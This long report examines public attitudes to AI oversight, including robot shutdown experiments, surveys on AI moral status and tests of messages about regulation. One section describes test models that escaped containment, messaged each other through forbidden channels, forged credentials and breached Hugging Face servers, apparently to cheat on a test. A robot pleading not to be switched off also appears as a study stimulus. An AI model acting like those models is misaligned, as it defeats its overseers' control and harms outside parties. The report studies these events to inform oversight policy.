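Even if the trust and control groups gave the same answers, the rhetoric could still have an effect. With 860 people per group and 86% support in both, the margin of error on the difference would be about 3.3 percentage points, and with 5,000 per group it would be about 1.4. A second stage could attribute the same sentences to named speakers, repeat them over several weeks, and ask about the three rules again a month later.

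## Does attachment to an AI make people reluctant to switch it off?

Some people hesitate to switch off a machine that seems alive, especially if it asks them not to. Describing AI as a partner could encourage this reluctance by making it seem like a person. But someone who hesitates to switch off a familiar machine may still want a law that requires powerful AI systems to have an off switch. The evidence comes from small laboratory experiments with robots, larger experiments on moral judgements, and opinion surveys. None of these studies directly tests whether attachment changes support for such a law.

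### A robot that asks to stay on

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) studied people's reactions to Nao, a small humanoid robot. Each of the 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with the robot, planning a week's activities and then playing a game in which it asked them to choose between things such as pizza and pasta. The researchers told participants that the study was testing a new algorithm, but an experimenter in another room was secretly controlling the robot's replies.

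The researchers randomly varied whether the robot was friendly or businesslike and whether it objected to being switched off. The friendly robot made jokes and talked about itself, while the businesslike one simply recorded participants' answers. Afterwards, the experimenter announced over a loudspeaker that saving the data might take some time and that participants could switch the robot off if they liked. In about half the sessions the robot responded, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared of staying in the dark, while in the others it was silent.

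Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 (30%) left the robot on, compared with 1 of the 42 who did not hear it. With so few participants, the true share for those who hear the plea could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 45%.

The friendly conversation most closely matches the language of partnership. It had no clear effect on whether people switched the robot off, though the groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect. People liked the friendly robot more, and those who liked the robot more felt more stress afterwards, but liking it did not make them hesitate longer before switching it off.

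Participants who did switch the robot off took an average of 10.0 seconds if it had objected and 4.7 seconds if it had not. Most of this difference came from people who had met the businesslike robot:

| Earlier conversation | Robot silent | Robot objected |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 5.1 seconds | 6.2 seconds |
| Businesslike | 4.3 seconds | 14.4 seconds |

Horstmann and colleagues suggest that people were confused when a machine that had shown no feelings had an emotional outburst. If so, the delay reflects surprise more than attachment. The times in that group also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 15.4 seconds, so a few very long waits probably raised the average.

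The 14 people who left the robot on could give more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for it, and six did not want to act against its will. One wrote, "Because Nao said he does not want to be switched off." Three said they had been given a free choice, two wondered whether the robot would keep interacting with them, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised by the robot's objection.

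Nobody had given these participants a reason to switch the robot off, and they lost nothing by leaving it on. Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots* says the 13 "refused to comply", but they had only been offered the choice of switching it off. The same article describes a 2007 experiment by Christoph Bartneck, a researcher in human-robot interaction, in which a talking, cat-like robot begged to stay on while a scientist told participants to switch it off. All of them eventually did. They hesitated about three times as long if the robot had been agreeable and intelligent in an earlier game, so friendliness can delay a shutdown even when it doesn't prevent one.

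An engineer responding to an emergency would be more like Bartneck's participants, with instructions and a reason to act. Hesitating for a few seconds would rarely matter, but refusing to switch the AI off could.

### Making a shutdown less upsetting

Even a machine without a face or a voice can provoke these reactions. Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, had 40 students sort screws for about two minutes while an industrial robotic arm leaned over and appeared to follow their work. A researcher then asked them to switch off the arm to "prevent overheating". For half the students, all the motors lost power at once, as usually happens when a robot is switched off, and the arm collapsed. For the others, the arm slowly folded inwards before the power went off.

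When the arm collapsed, 17 of 20 students described the movement negatively, often as dying. When it folded up, only 3 of 20 did, and most of the others said it was going to sleep or returning to its resting position. The experiment measured how students felt about switching the arm off, and those feelings apparently stopped none of them from pressing the button, since all 40 described the shutdown.

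Students who saw the arm fold up also rated it as more likeable, more intelligent and more lifelike. A gentle shutdown can therefore make a machine seem more alive and still be less upsetting. This suggests that people's reluctance to switch off a machine depends on how it shuts down, not only on how alive it seems. Most chatbots have no body, so designers would need to test whether a calm closing message, or an assurance that the system's memory is safe, has a similar effect. Bartneck told Popular Science that people hesitate particularly when a robot would lose its memory or personality.

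### Which AI traits make people care

*Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024) examined which traits make it seem wrong to harm an AI. In a conjoint experiment, 1,163 US adults each saw 13 pairs of imaginary AIs and chose which AI in each pair would be more morally wrong to harm. Each description covered seven of eleven features, with the details varied at random.

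The table shows how much each trait raised an AI's chance of being chosen. For most traits, it compares an AI that has the trait "to a great extent" with one that does not have it at all.

| Trait | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgements | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | 17.6 |
| Has a humanlike body rather than none | 15.9 |
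| Tries to avoid damage | 12.2 |
| Communicates in human language | 11.3 |
| Acts autonomously | 10.6 |
| Has a complex program | 9.1 |

An AI intended for companionship also had an advantage of about 8 to 12 points over one intended for business, entertainment or scientific experiments. Advocates of partnership tend to describe AI as cooperative, caring and able to understand people. These traits had some of the largest effects, so describing AI this way could plausibly make people more concerned about harming it.

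A forced choice shows which AI people cared about more, but not how much they cared about either. The question was also about harm, and people may not consider it harmful to switch off a system that someone can restart.

Ladak and colleagues suggest that people see AI as threatening and therefore save most of their concern for systems with good intentions. If they are right, sympathy should fall when an AI is caught doing something dangerous, which is when a shutdown is most likely to be needed. A system that is pleasant to its users but dangerous in ways they cannot see is a harder case, because they might have to choose between their own experience and a warning from its developer.

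### When users lose a chatbot

People have much longer to become attached to a chatbot than they do in a ten-minute experiment. Ladak and colleagues cite a study of the companion chatbot Replika in which users felt guilty about causing its "death" when they deleted the app.

When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and OpenAI soon restored the model for paying customers. Protests like this are poor evidence about public opinion because protesters are a self-selected minority, and some of these users just preferred the older model for their work. They were also objecting to a commercial decision about one product. Nobody had told them that GPT-4o was dangerous, and someone could want it back and still want OpenAI to be able to stop it in an emergency.

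The episode does show that a company can have a commercial reason to keep a popular model running. If evidence of danger were ambiguous, the company might delay withdrawing the model to avoid angering customers. A legal duty to withdraw dangerous models would help counter that pressure, so users' attachment may strengthen the case for such a law.

### Moral concern alongside support for restrictions

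In surveys about AI that can feel, respondents express both concern for it and a wish to restrict it. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. They defined subjective experience as experiencing the world from a single point of view, including perceptions and feelings such as pleasure and pain.

The median member of the public put the chance that some AI system already had subjective experience at 5%, rising to 60% by 2100. Among the researchers surveyed, the median estimates were 1% and 70%. The median member of the public said they would need to be about 67% confident before giving an AI at least some moral consideration. By that standard, a typical respondent would not have thought any AI system in 2024 qualified.

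The survey also asked what people would owe an AI if they were confident that it had subjective experience. Of the results that Dreksler and colleagues discuss, the closest to a question about shutdown is that 49% of the public and 35% of researchers supported "computing rights", such as maintenance, self-development and access to energy. A right to energy could conflict with an off switch, but someone might support that right and still accept an emergency shutdown, just as people with a right to liberty can be arrested. Respondents agreed much more about responsibilities, with strong majorities of both groups saying that such an AI should be accountable for its actions.

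Most of the public also favoured precautions, with 85% wanting developers to start putting safeguards in place now and 66% wanting governments to regulate immediately. A majority (59%) thought AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, while 14% disagreed. But only 31% supported a government ban on such AI, and 41% opposed one.

The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to AI and other nonhuman minds, has found much more support for a ban. In late 2024 it surveyed 1,099 US adults chosen to match the population, and 66% of those with an opinion supported banning the development of sentient AI, up from 58% in 2021 and 62% in 2023 (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*). The institute ran another survey in 2025, but *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) doesn't report its results.

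Differences in counting explain part of the gap between 31% and 66%. The institute left out people with no opinion, whereas the 31% figure includes neutral answers in the total. If only those who agreed or disagreed are counted, the 31% becomes 43%. Recruitment also matters, since support for the ban was 57% when the institute asked 1,510 people from Prolific, an online platform for research participants. The remaining gap may come from wording. "Sentient AI" might remind people of frightening films, while a definition of subjective experience probably does not. It is therefore safer to say that most Americans want precautions than that most want a ban.

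People can support a ban on sentient AI and still care how it is treated. In the institute's 2023 survey, 71% agreed that sentient AI deserves to be treated with respect, and that probably included many who wanted to ban it. Some may want a ban because sentient AI could threaten people, and others because it could suffer. People in the second group might be especially reluctant to switch off a sentient AI that already existed. Support for a ban on creating sentient AI is therefore only indirect evidence that people would accept shutting it down.

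Experiments also suggest that concern for AI can grow without weakening support for restrictions. When Pauketat and colleagues described their imaginary assistant as autonomous, agreement with statements such as "Robots/AIs deserve to be treated with respect" rose by 0.44 standard deviations. Support for bans did not clearly change, and the results make it unlikely that it fell by more than about a quarter of a point on the seven-point scale. In their second experiment, describing the assistant as sentient raised both support for bans and one of two measures of moral concern, but the effect on support for bans was inconsistent across their experiments.

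People recruited through Prolific showed less moral concern for AI than the nationally representative sample, and differences in age, politics, experience with AI and similar characteristics explained only about 4% of that gap. Both the conjoint experiment and the experiments on autonomy and sentience recruited through Prolific, so their participants may have been less easily moved to sympathy for AI than the wider public.

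### From one machine to a law

By a rough calculation, attachment might lower support for an off-switch law by about 5 percentage points, from 86% to 81%. In the Sentience Institute's nationally representative survey, 17% of respondents believed that sentient AI already exists. The calculation assumes that 30% of these people, the same share as left the pleading robot on, would go from supporting the law to opposing it. This assumption is generous, because it treats a choice about one robot, made with nothing at stake, as a settled political view. Attachment could have a larger effect if many more people came to regard AI systems as friends or as conscious.

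Attachment may matter more in the person who has to use the switch. In the earlier calculation, a switch that worked 80% of the time was worth 6 units when the system had a 90% chance of being safe and the possible loss was 100. If the switch depended on one operator, and 30% of operators would not press it, it would work only 56% of the time and be worth 3.6 units. Letting a second person press it would raise its value to about 5.3 if the two decided independently, but they might both give in if they heard the same plea.

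The 30% figure is probably too high for trained staff with clear instructions, since everyone in Bartneck's experiment obeyed. Developers could also train systems not to plead, or make the switch automatic. But automatic systems can fail, as OpenAI's did in September 2026, and then someone has to stop the AI by hand.

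## Which arguments raise or lower support for oversight?

Arguments about AI's benefits and dangers change what people think of AI much more than they change support for regulating it. In the two experiments that measured both, warnings raised support for regulation by about a tenth of a standard deviation (SD), and good news lowered it by less, if at all. The researchers randomly varied the facts and reasons people read, not just the wording. But these and similar experiments measured support for regulation in general or for wider use of AI, and none measured support for monitoring, shutdown capability or containment. Some popular claims about what persuades people are based only on polls.

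### Good news about energy use

The experiment by Brodeur and colleagues provides the best evidence that optimism about AI can weaken support for regulation. They divided 2,142 Americans into five groups of about 430. Two groups read that AI could cut energy use in US buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% if combined with energy-efficiency policies and low-carbon power. Two others read that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland does. The fifth group read nothing. Everyone then rated, from −100 to +100, how much they agreed that AI companies should face stricter environmental regulation.

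People who read no text gave an average rating of 41.7, so they already favoured stricter rules. The positive text lowered the average by 4.2 points and the negative text raised it by 5.4. Judging by the paper's margins of error, the ratings had a standard deviation (SD) of about 51 points, so these effects are about 0.08 and 0.11 SD.

The paper's abstract reports that positive messages lowered support for regulation, but the detailed results are less certain. The true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between a fall of 9.8 points and a rise of 1.4. Even the more lenient planned test, which looked only for a fall, gave a p-value of 0.069, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The 9.7-point gap between the positive and negative texts is much too large to be due to chance, so the content of the messages did affect support.

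The same texts affected beliefs far more than support for regulation. Ratings of AI's impact on the environment rose by 20.5 points after the good news and fell by 29.4 after the bad news. Support for regulation changed about a fifth as much in each case, probably because people have other reasons for wanting rules. Someone who learns that AI can save energy may still think that technology companies pollute too much.

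The positive text raised support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points, more than three times as much as it lowered support for regulation.

Brodeur and colleagues also attributed each text to either a scientific study or a news article, but the source made little difference. Both sources are fairly neutral, so the result doesn't show how people would respond to the same claims from an AI company.

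A message that AI saves energy differs considerably from "build trust with AI instead of trying to control it". The energy text gave figures about the harm that the proposed regulation was meant to reduce, so readers who believed the figures had a reason to think the regulation was less necessary. The trust slogan might have a smaller effect because it offers no evidence that AI is safe. But it might have a larger one because it openly rejects control, whereas the energy text partly credited government policy for the savings. In a closer test, researchers would tell people that an AI system had passed its safety tests and then ask whether it still needed an off switch.

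### Benefits against risks

In May 2024, researchers tested longer messages on about 3,000 Americans. One group read a mock news article of roughly 400 words about AI's benefits, and another read a similar article about its risks. Both articles covered health care, jobs, public safety and education. One of the benefits described was teaching tailored to each pupil, and one of the risks was that pupils might no longer learn to write. A third group read only a one-sentence definition of AI.

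The article about risks raised the perceived importance of federal regulation by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale, or about 0.12 SD. The article about benefits did not clearly lower it. With groups of this size, a measured fall of about 0.16 points would have been statistically significant, so any real fall was probably small.

Support for developing AI further changed more. It rose by 0.24 points after the article about benefits and fell by 0.67 after the one about risks. The reported figures for whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks are exactly the same, so one pair may be a copying error. The article about risks also led to a 0.31-point rise in agreement that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before they release more AI applications. This question is closer to oversight than a general one about regulation, though "all the problems" is an impossible standard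 if people take it literally.

The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the third group had no article to read. The remaining readers may therefore have been more patient or more interested in AI than the third group, which could have slightly raised or lowered every effect.

The length of a message may also matter. In an older American experiment, people read a single sentence saying that AI could improve lives or that it could end humanity. Support for developing AI was 58% with no message, 59% after the hopeful sentence and 55% after the frightening one. Most trust-versus-control rhetoric is about as short. A speech that repeats a slogan and gives reasons for it might have more effect.

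In a German experiment with 862 people, an article that emphasised AI's progress made readers trust AI more than an article that emphasised its risks did. But a benefit does not remove the need for a rule. A patient who learns that AI can detect cancer has as much reason as before to want someone to test it, and perhaps more, because they now expect to depend on it. Good news should weaken support for a rule mainly when it suggests that the harm the rule prevents is unlikely. That might explain why the text about energy appeared to lower support for environmental regulation while the article about general benefits had no clear effect. But the two results are close enough that the difference could be due to chance.

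Warnings can also have side effects. The article about risks made people less confident that science solves more problems than it creates, and the text that Hou and colleagues used about dangers reduced confidence in safety testing.

### What industry arguments achieve

Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026) tested five arguments that companies and public bodies make for AI. Teneo advises companies on communications, so it has a commercial interest in showing that well-chosen arguments change minds. But it published the results for the four arguments that had no clear effect, which makes the fifth result more credible.

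The survey covered 2,004 British adults in February 2026. About 330 people saw no argument, and five groups of similar size each read one argument of about 130 words. Everyone then said whether they supported the increasing use of AI in the UK.

| Argument | Support for wider use of AI |
|---|---|
| No argument | 45% |
| AI will make Britain a global success | 48% |
| AI can make everyone better off | 46% |
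| AI will transform everyday life | 52% |
| AI will revolutionise public services | 56% |
| AI can be developed and used safely | 45% |

Only the argument about public services produced a statistically significant rise, and the rise remains significant under a stricter threshold that allows for five comparisons. The rise was 10 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 3 to 18. People who liked this argument mostly mentioned the National Health Service, especially shorter waiting times.

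The safety argument is the most relevant to oversight. Its readers were told that the most powerful and risky uses of AI should face strict regulation, that developers should test systems properly, and that humans should stay accountable for big decisions. The text ended by suggesting that these steps could help build confidence, so it presented control as a route to trust. Of its readers, 63% found it believable and 60% found it relevant to them, the highest relevance score of the five arguments. Yet their support for AI was the same as that of people who had read nothing.

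This result casts doubt on the British MPs' expectation that stronger safeguards would make people trust and adopt AI. Safety was the public's leading worry in the same survey, with 47% naming either unpredictable harms or fraud and abuse as AI's main drawback, but a short promise of safeguards apparently did not relieve it. Real safeguards might do more than a promise. The groups were also small enough that the survey could have missed a change in support of up to about 8 points in either direction.

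Teneo did not ask whether any of the arguments changed support for regulation. Someone who wants AI to shorten hospital waiting lists may also want a regulator to check it first. The energy experiment suggests that a company could win support for its products this way without greatly reducing support for regulation.

### Would people accept falling behind China?

American politicians who oppose strict rules often warn that China will take the lead in AI. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered US voters surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter regulation even if it might mean giving up the US lead. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats or independents, but more of them favoured regulation on these terms than opposed it. The polling firm Change Research, where Swartz works, had found a similar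 majority in March 2025, when it asked about stricter rules that would make American companies less competitive. Most voters in that survey also wanted the United States to keep its lead.

These polls show that many people hold both preferences and choose safety when the two conflict. They don't show whether mentioning China lowers support for regulation. To find that out, the pollsters would have had to ask a random half of the sample about the same rules without mentioning China. Swartz does not give the size of the majority, so readers can't compare it with the majorities in polls that leave China out.

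*The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) randomly varied a reference to China, but probably in a question that was not about oversight. British respondents rated how important it was for the UK to develop its own AI capabilities. When the question mentioned no other country, 53% chose "extremely" or "very" important, compared with 63% when it contrasted domestic development with relying on American technology, and 55% when it added "before China does". A later chart in the same work presents matching figures as support for strong laws to regulate AI. However, the full wording that Stone quotes is about developing AI, so the result is more likely to concern national independence than oversight. People who want a British AI industry could still disagree about how strictly to regulate it.

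### Billionaires and party politics

Stone also argues that campaigners can unite voters from opposing parties by presenting AI regulation as a way to curb the power of billionaires. The late-2025 survey appears with two sample sizes because YouGov interviewed 2,911 adults, but 137 of them received a weight of zero, leaving 2,774 in the results. Those 137 preferred not to give their ethnicity or education, which the weighting depended on.

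Respondents chose between reining in "the unchecked power of the billionaires" and supporting the businesses, engineers and scientists who develop technologies such as AI. Overall, 64% wanted to rein in billionaires and 27% chose the alternative.

| Party supported | Rein in billionaires | Support business and engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 90% | 6% |
| Labour | 62% | 31% |
| Reform UK | 55% | 34% |
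| Conservative | 47% | 49% |

Most supporters of both the left-wing Greens and the right-wing Reform UK chose the same side, which is unusual in British politics. But respondents had to choose between two one-sided statements, neither of which mentioned an oversight measure. Someone might want to curb billionaires through taxes and have no opinion about AI off switches. Stone did not compare support for AI rules among people who had and had not read about billionaires, so there is no evidence that the argument changes anyone's mind.

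Support for regulation was higher on a plainer question in the same survey. Strong laws to make companies keep AI safe were the choice of 85% of respondents, while 10% chose the alternative: "We should trust companies to innovate responsibly", and government should not stand in the way with more rules.

Another question came even closer to trust-versus-control rhetoric about oversight. Respondents chose between trusting leading AI companies to manage safety voluntarily, so that bureaucracy would not slow innovation, and giving the government powers to "investigate, audit, and, if necessary, halt risky AI systems". They preferred government powers by 57 points, or roughly 72% to 16%. The question cannot show whether hearing the case for trust first lowered support for those powers.

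Stone asked this question again later in the survey, after respondents had seen other material about AI companies, and the margin grew to 62 points. Every respondent saw the material, so it is unclear whether it caused the change or whether people answer a little differently the second time.

The survey also asked people to rate recorded messages for persuasiveness from 0 to 100. A proposal for an independent regulator that could switch off unsafe systems scored 72.7. A message about keeping AI under human control to prevent runaway risks scored 70.4, and one about innovation and growth scored 67.1. These scores are a poor guide to which message would raise support for oversight, because people can like a message without changing their minds, as Teneo found with its safety argument.

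### Information and experience

An experiment by Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv gives some reason to doubt that people will want less control over AI as they get used to it, as companies might hope. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes how the researchers randomly assigned more than 1,500 workers to take instructions from either a human manager or an algorithm. Weeks later, they asked the workers about using AI in government decisions on issues like policing, welfare and education.

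Working for an algorithm affected people's job satisfaction and performance, but it did not change their views on government use of AI, whether or not they had enjoyed the experience. Perhaps they saw little connection between a computer that assigns tasks and one that helps decide who receives welfare payments. A temporary job is also a limited test of familiarity, and years of daily use could have a different effect.

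Sceptical workers became more supportive of government use of AI after reading that it could make decisions more accurate and consistent. Reading about risks such as racial bias reduced support. These changes were still present days later, but King's College London does not report how large they were.

Margalit and Raviv measured support for using AI, which can fall without support for oversight rising. A person who learns that an algorithm is biased against black defendants might want a judge to oversee it by reviewing its recommendations, or might want courts to stop using it. Still, the results suggest that facts about what AI does may influence people more than general appeals to trust it, since a general appeal gives them nothing new to consider.

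### How large are the effects, and do they last?

The table compares the effects in SDs, estimated from the published percentages, p-values and margins of error.

| Message | What people rated | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI saves energy | Stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −0.08 SD (could be chance) |
| AI uses a lot of energy | Stricter environmental rules for AI companies | +0.11 SD |
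| AI has many benefits | Importance of federal regulation | No clear change |
| AI has many risks | Importance of federal regulation | +0.12 SD |
| AI will improve public services | Wider use of AI | +0.26 SD |
| AI can be used safely | Wider use of AI | No clear change |

If oversight measures responded like environmental rules, a fall of 0.08 SD would reduce support from 65% to about 62%, and a rise of 0.12 SD would increase it to about 69%.

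All the figures in the table come from people who had just read one side of an argument. Outside an experiment, they would usually hear a reply. Chong and Druckman found in experiments that opposing arguments tend to cancel out when people receive them together. The strength of an argument mattered more than how often people heard it, so a strong case for oversight could remain persuasive even when people repeatedly hear a weak case against it. The American poll questions that gave an argument from each side offer some evidence of this, since most voters still backed testing AI.

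When days or weeks separated the opposing messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier message had faded. But people who had thought carefully about the issue when they first read about it tended to keep their original opinion despite later messages.

A simple calculation shows how fading and repetition might interact. Suppose that a hopeful message about AI lowers support for regulation by 0.08 SD and that half of any effect disappears each week. If people read such a message every week, the total effect would approach:

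*0.08 + 0.04 + 0.02 + … = 0.16 SD*

Repetition would therefore double the effect of a single reading but not increase it further. If people also read a weekly warning that raised support by 0.11 SD, the warnings' effect would build to 0.22 SD, leaving support about 0.06 SD higher than it began. The rate of fading is invented, and real messages probably lose some force with repetition. But the example shows why an experiment that tests only one side's message can predict the wrong direction of change when both sides are campaigning.

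Opponents of an oversight bill would probably gain most from a campaign in the last few days before a vote, when earlier warnings have faded and supporters have little time to reply. They would gain least among voters who had already thought about why the bill was needed.

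## How could oversight be explained better?

Explaining an oversight bill well means giving people an accurate idea of it, including what it costs and what it cannot do. This can conflict with a campaigner's aim of getting the bill passed, because leaving out a drawback usually makes a proposal more popular. Most people who have tested messages about AI wanted to persuade or to get people to act, so their results need checking both for how strong the evidence is and for whether it is relevant to understanding.

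### Name the measure

In July and August 2026, the message-testing firm Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. According to *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), conservatives grudgingly accepted regulation after hearing about AI's present problems and future risks, but in both rounds they were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation" because they mistrusted bureaucracy. The script proposed six measures, including government tests of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a kill switch.

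Liberals liked the specific measures too, but some worried that companies would ignore the rules or that government would enforce them badly. "Who's regulating the regulators?" one woman asked. Some conservative men objected that American rules would not bind China, and most of them favoured a binding international agreement. To answer these concerns, an explanation of a measure would need to say who would enforce it and address what other countries would do.

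The advice to be specific is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. "More regulation" could mean a safety test or paperwork, and a listener who dislikes government will probably imagine the paperwork. The evidence comes from a few small groups that heard the same script and discussed it together, so one confident speaker could have influenced the rest. Nobody randomly assigned some people to hear about a kill switch and others to hear about "more regulation".

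### Use a real incident, and tell it accurately

In the first round, the script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. This was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of how OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Risks that had seemed like scaremongering in July now seemed real to them.

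The incident may well have caused this change, but the script changed in other ways too. The second version admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that it is dehumanising, which scored much better. Either change could have made listeners more receptive to what followed. A proper test would randomly assign people to hear either the warnings or the incident, with the rest of the script unchanged.

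The main first-hand account of the incident is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, six days after the last focus group. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models that had weaker safeguards than its public products. The models got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet, left messages for one another through channels they were not allowed to use, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's servers. They obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face, but OpenAI's customer data was unaffected.

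The incident is useful for explaining oversight because it involved all three kinds of measure.

| Measure | What happened |
|---|---|
| Containment | The models reached the internet through an internal service that the test environment was allowed to use |
| Monitoring | Staff noticed forbidden messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in July did not realise how significant these were |
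| Shutdown | OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, eight days after the models first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers |

Better monitoring would probably have helped more in this incident than a faster kill switch. A kill switch would have done nothing during those eight days, because OpenAI did not yet know there was anything to stop. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert. Someone who hears only that "an AI escaped" might conclude that the answer is a kill switch.

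A short version of the story can also mislead people about why the models did it. OpenAI concluded that they were mainly trying to cheat on a test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the models discussed on their message board came from those 198. Many models already had the answer they needed but kept going because they overestimated how strict the grading was. This differs from the plot of *Terminator*, which participants mentioned, but it is still alarming because it means that a model can do serious damage without trying to harm anyone.

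In its message outline, Engagious also says that the model engaged in deception. OpenAI's list of the models' main faults includes cheating, persistence at apparently impossible tasks, unauthorised communication and adopting one another's goals, but not deception. The models did forge login credentials, which deceives a computer system. Listeners who hear "deception" will probably imagine a model lying to a person, so a careful speaker would say that the models forged login credentials.

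People can also agree about the facts and draw different lessons. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and promised to strengthen its own safeguards. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said it showed that safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). He wanted AI to be widely available to people who defend computer systems, while Engagious used the same events to argue for regulation. An honest explanation would therefore present the incident as a reason to take the danger seriously, and argue separately for any particular rule.

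An experiment led by Tabi Ward, described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, provides better evidence that stories raise concern. In it, 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about a danger such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots or AI-designed chemical weapons. One version of each story followed a single victim, while the other gave statistics on the scale of the problem. Every story increased concern about AI risks, but the versions about a victim increased it significantly more.

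So a vivid case probably raises concern, though earlier experiments suggest that support for regulation changes much less than beliefs about AI do. A vivid case can also make a rare event seem common, because people judge how often something happens partly by how easily they can think of an example. Statistics would correct that mistake, but Ward's readers found them less moving. A speaker who cares about accuracy should give both the case and the statistics, and admit it when nobody knows how common the problem is.

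### What moves people to act

Researchers who want to mobilise the public have asked which of AI's harms would make people sign a petition or contact a politician. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time, so they saw a typical message about three times.

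Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, while inequality, mental health and the risk of human extinction did worst. The results also varied between groups:

| Group | What stood out |
|---|---|
| Aged 18–24 | Extinction ranked fourth of six, higher than in most groups |
| Aged 25–34 | Strongest response to inequality |
| Aged 35–44 | More attentive to mental health |
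| Aged 65 and over | Strongest response to jobs and children |
| Women | Stronger response to children than men |
| Trump voters | Stronger response to weapons of mass destruction |

This method ranks themes against each other, so one has to come last even if its messages work nearly as well as the rest. If every message raised support for a policy by 10 points, except those about extinction, which raised it by 8, extinction would still rank last. With only three messages on each theme, a single bad one can also greatly lower the theme's average. This happened with mental health, where the average was lowered by a line about AI being a good therapist until it made someone doubt reality.

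In the focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to jobs with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. This casts some doubt on the claim that jobs are the best theme for getting people to act, since a message that people find compelling in a survey may not get them to attend a meeting.

The same paper divides people into audiences, using a separate survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries. An algorithm sorted respondents into 20 segments based on their answers to 15 questions about AI and the wider world. The researchers picked out five segments whose members were likely to take civic action and were either unusually worried about AI or thought their jobs were exposed to it. They recommend two in particular. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI a great deal, worry about its risks and are politically active, while "World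 Guardians" are also likely to vote and to act on their concerns. The message test was a different survey, so it does not show which message would work best on either group.

*UK Compass* also argues for sorting people by attitude. Its six British "mindsets" predict how people respond to messages better than any single demographic characteristic does. This is not very surprising, because the mindsets are built from people's views on AI, which ought to predict their reaction to a message about AI better than their age does.

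Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, has run the largest randomised test of this kind. Its article on ZNetwork, *The data center fight is going global*, says that the trial tested 11 arguments on 3,467 participants. Environmental damage was the strongest predictor of willingness to act, job losses ranked much lower, and extinction came last. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur, adds that the participants were British adults and that the researchers had registered their plan in advance. It reports index scores of 100 for environmental damage, 58 for jobs, 38 for damage to relationships and 14 for extinction.

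These scores do not mean that 14% of people would act on extinction, or that the environment is seven times as persuasive. The essay also reports that more than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signing is better evidence than a stated intention, but the figure should be compared with the share who would have signed without reading anything. If each person read one argument, each argument had about 315 readers. With groups of that size, the study could reliably distinguish a signing rate of 25% from one of 35%, but not from one of 30%, so the order of arguments with similar scores is uncertain.

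Anger was the emotion most closely linked to action. But the researchers in this trial randomly assigned arguments, not emotions, so the link is a correlation. People who were already inclined to protest may get angry more easily. A speaker who used this result as a reason to make an audience angry would be assuming that anger leads to action, which the trial didn't test, and would probably not help anyone understand an off switch.

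The American and British results differ on jobs, perhaps because one study asked people to rank messages and the other measured willingness to act. The American study also left out the environment, which did best in the British study. The results are consistent on extinction, so the advice not to *begin* with it is fairly well supported in both countries, at least for getting people to act.

### Match the harm to the measure

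This advice has a serious limitation. Shutdown capability and containment mainly protect people from AI systems that behave dangerously, and the messages about that danger did worst. An off switch does not save jobs, and monitoring a model does not reduce a data centre's water use. A campaign that won support for an off switch by talking about unemployment would mislead people about what the switch does, and they might feel cheated when the layoffs continued.

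Campaigners reply, as the extinction essay does, that narrow harms can lead to broad laws. After the death of Molly Russell, a British teenager, her father campaigned about the material that Instagram's algorithm had shown her, and the Online Safety Act that followed covers far more than one platform. The essay predicts something similar for AI, since rules written to protect children or jobs may require testing, incident reports and independent oversight that would also help with the most advanced models. But it calls this overlap its "least proven claim". Social Change Lab's trial could not settle the question either, because the group's aim, as it told potential funders on Manifund, was to turn passive concern into active participation.

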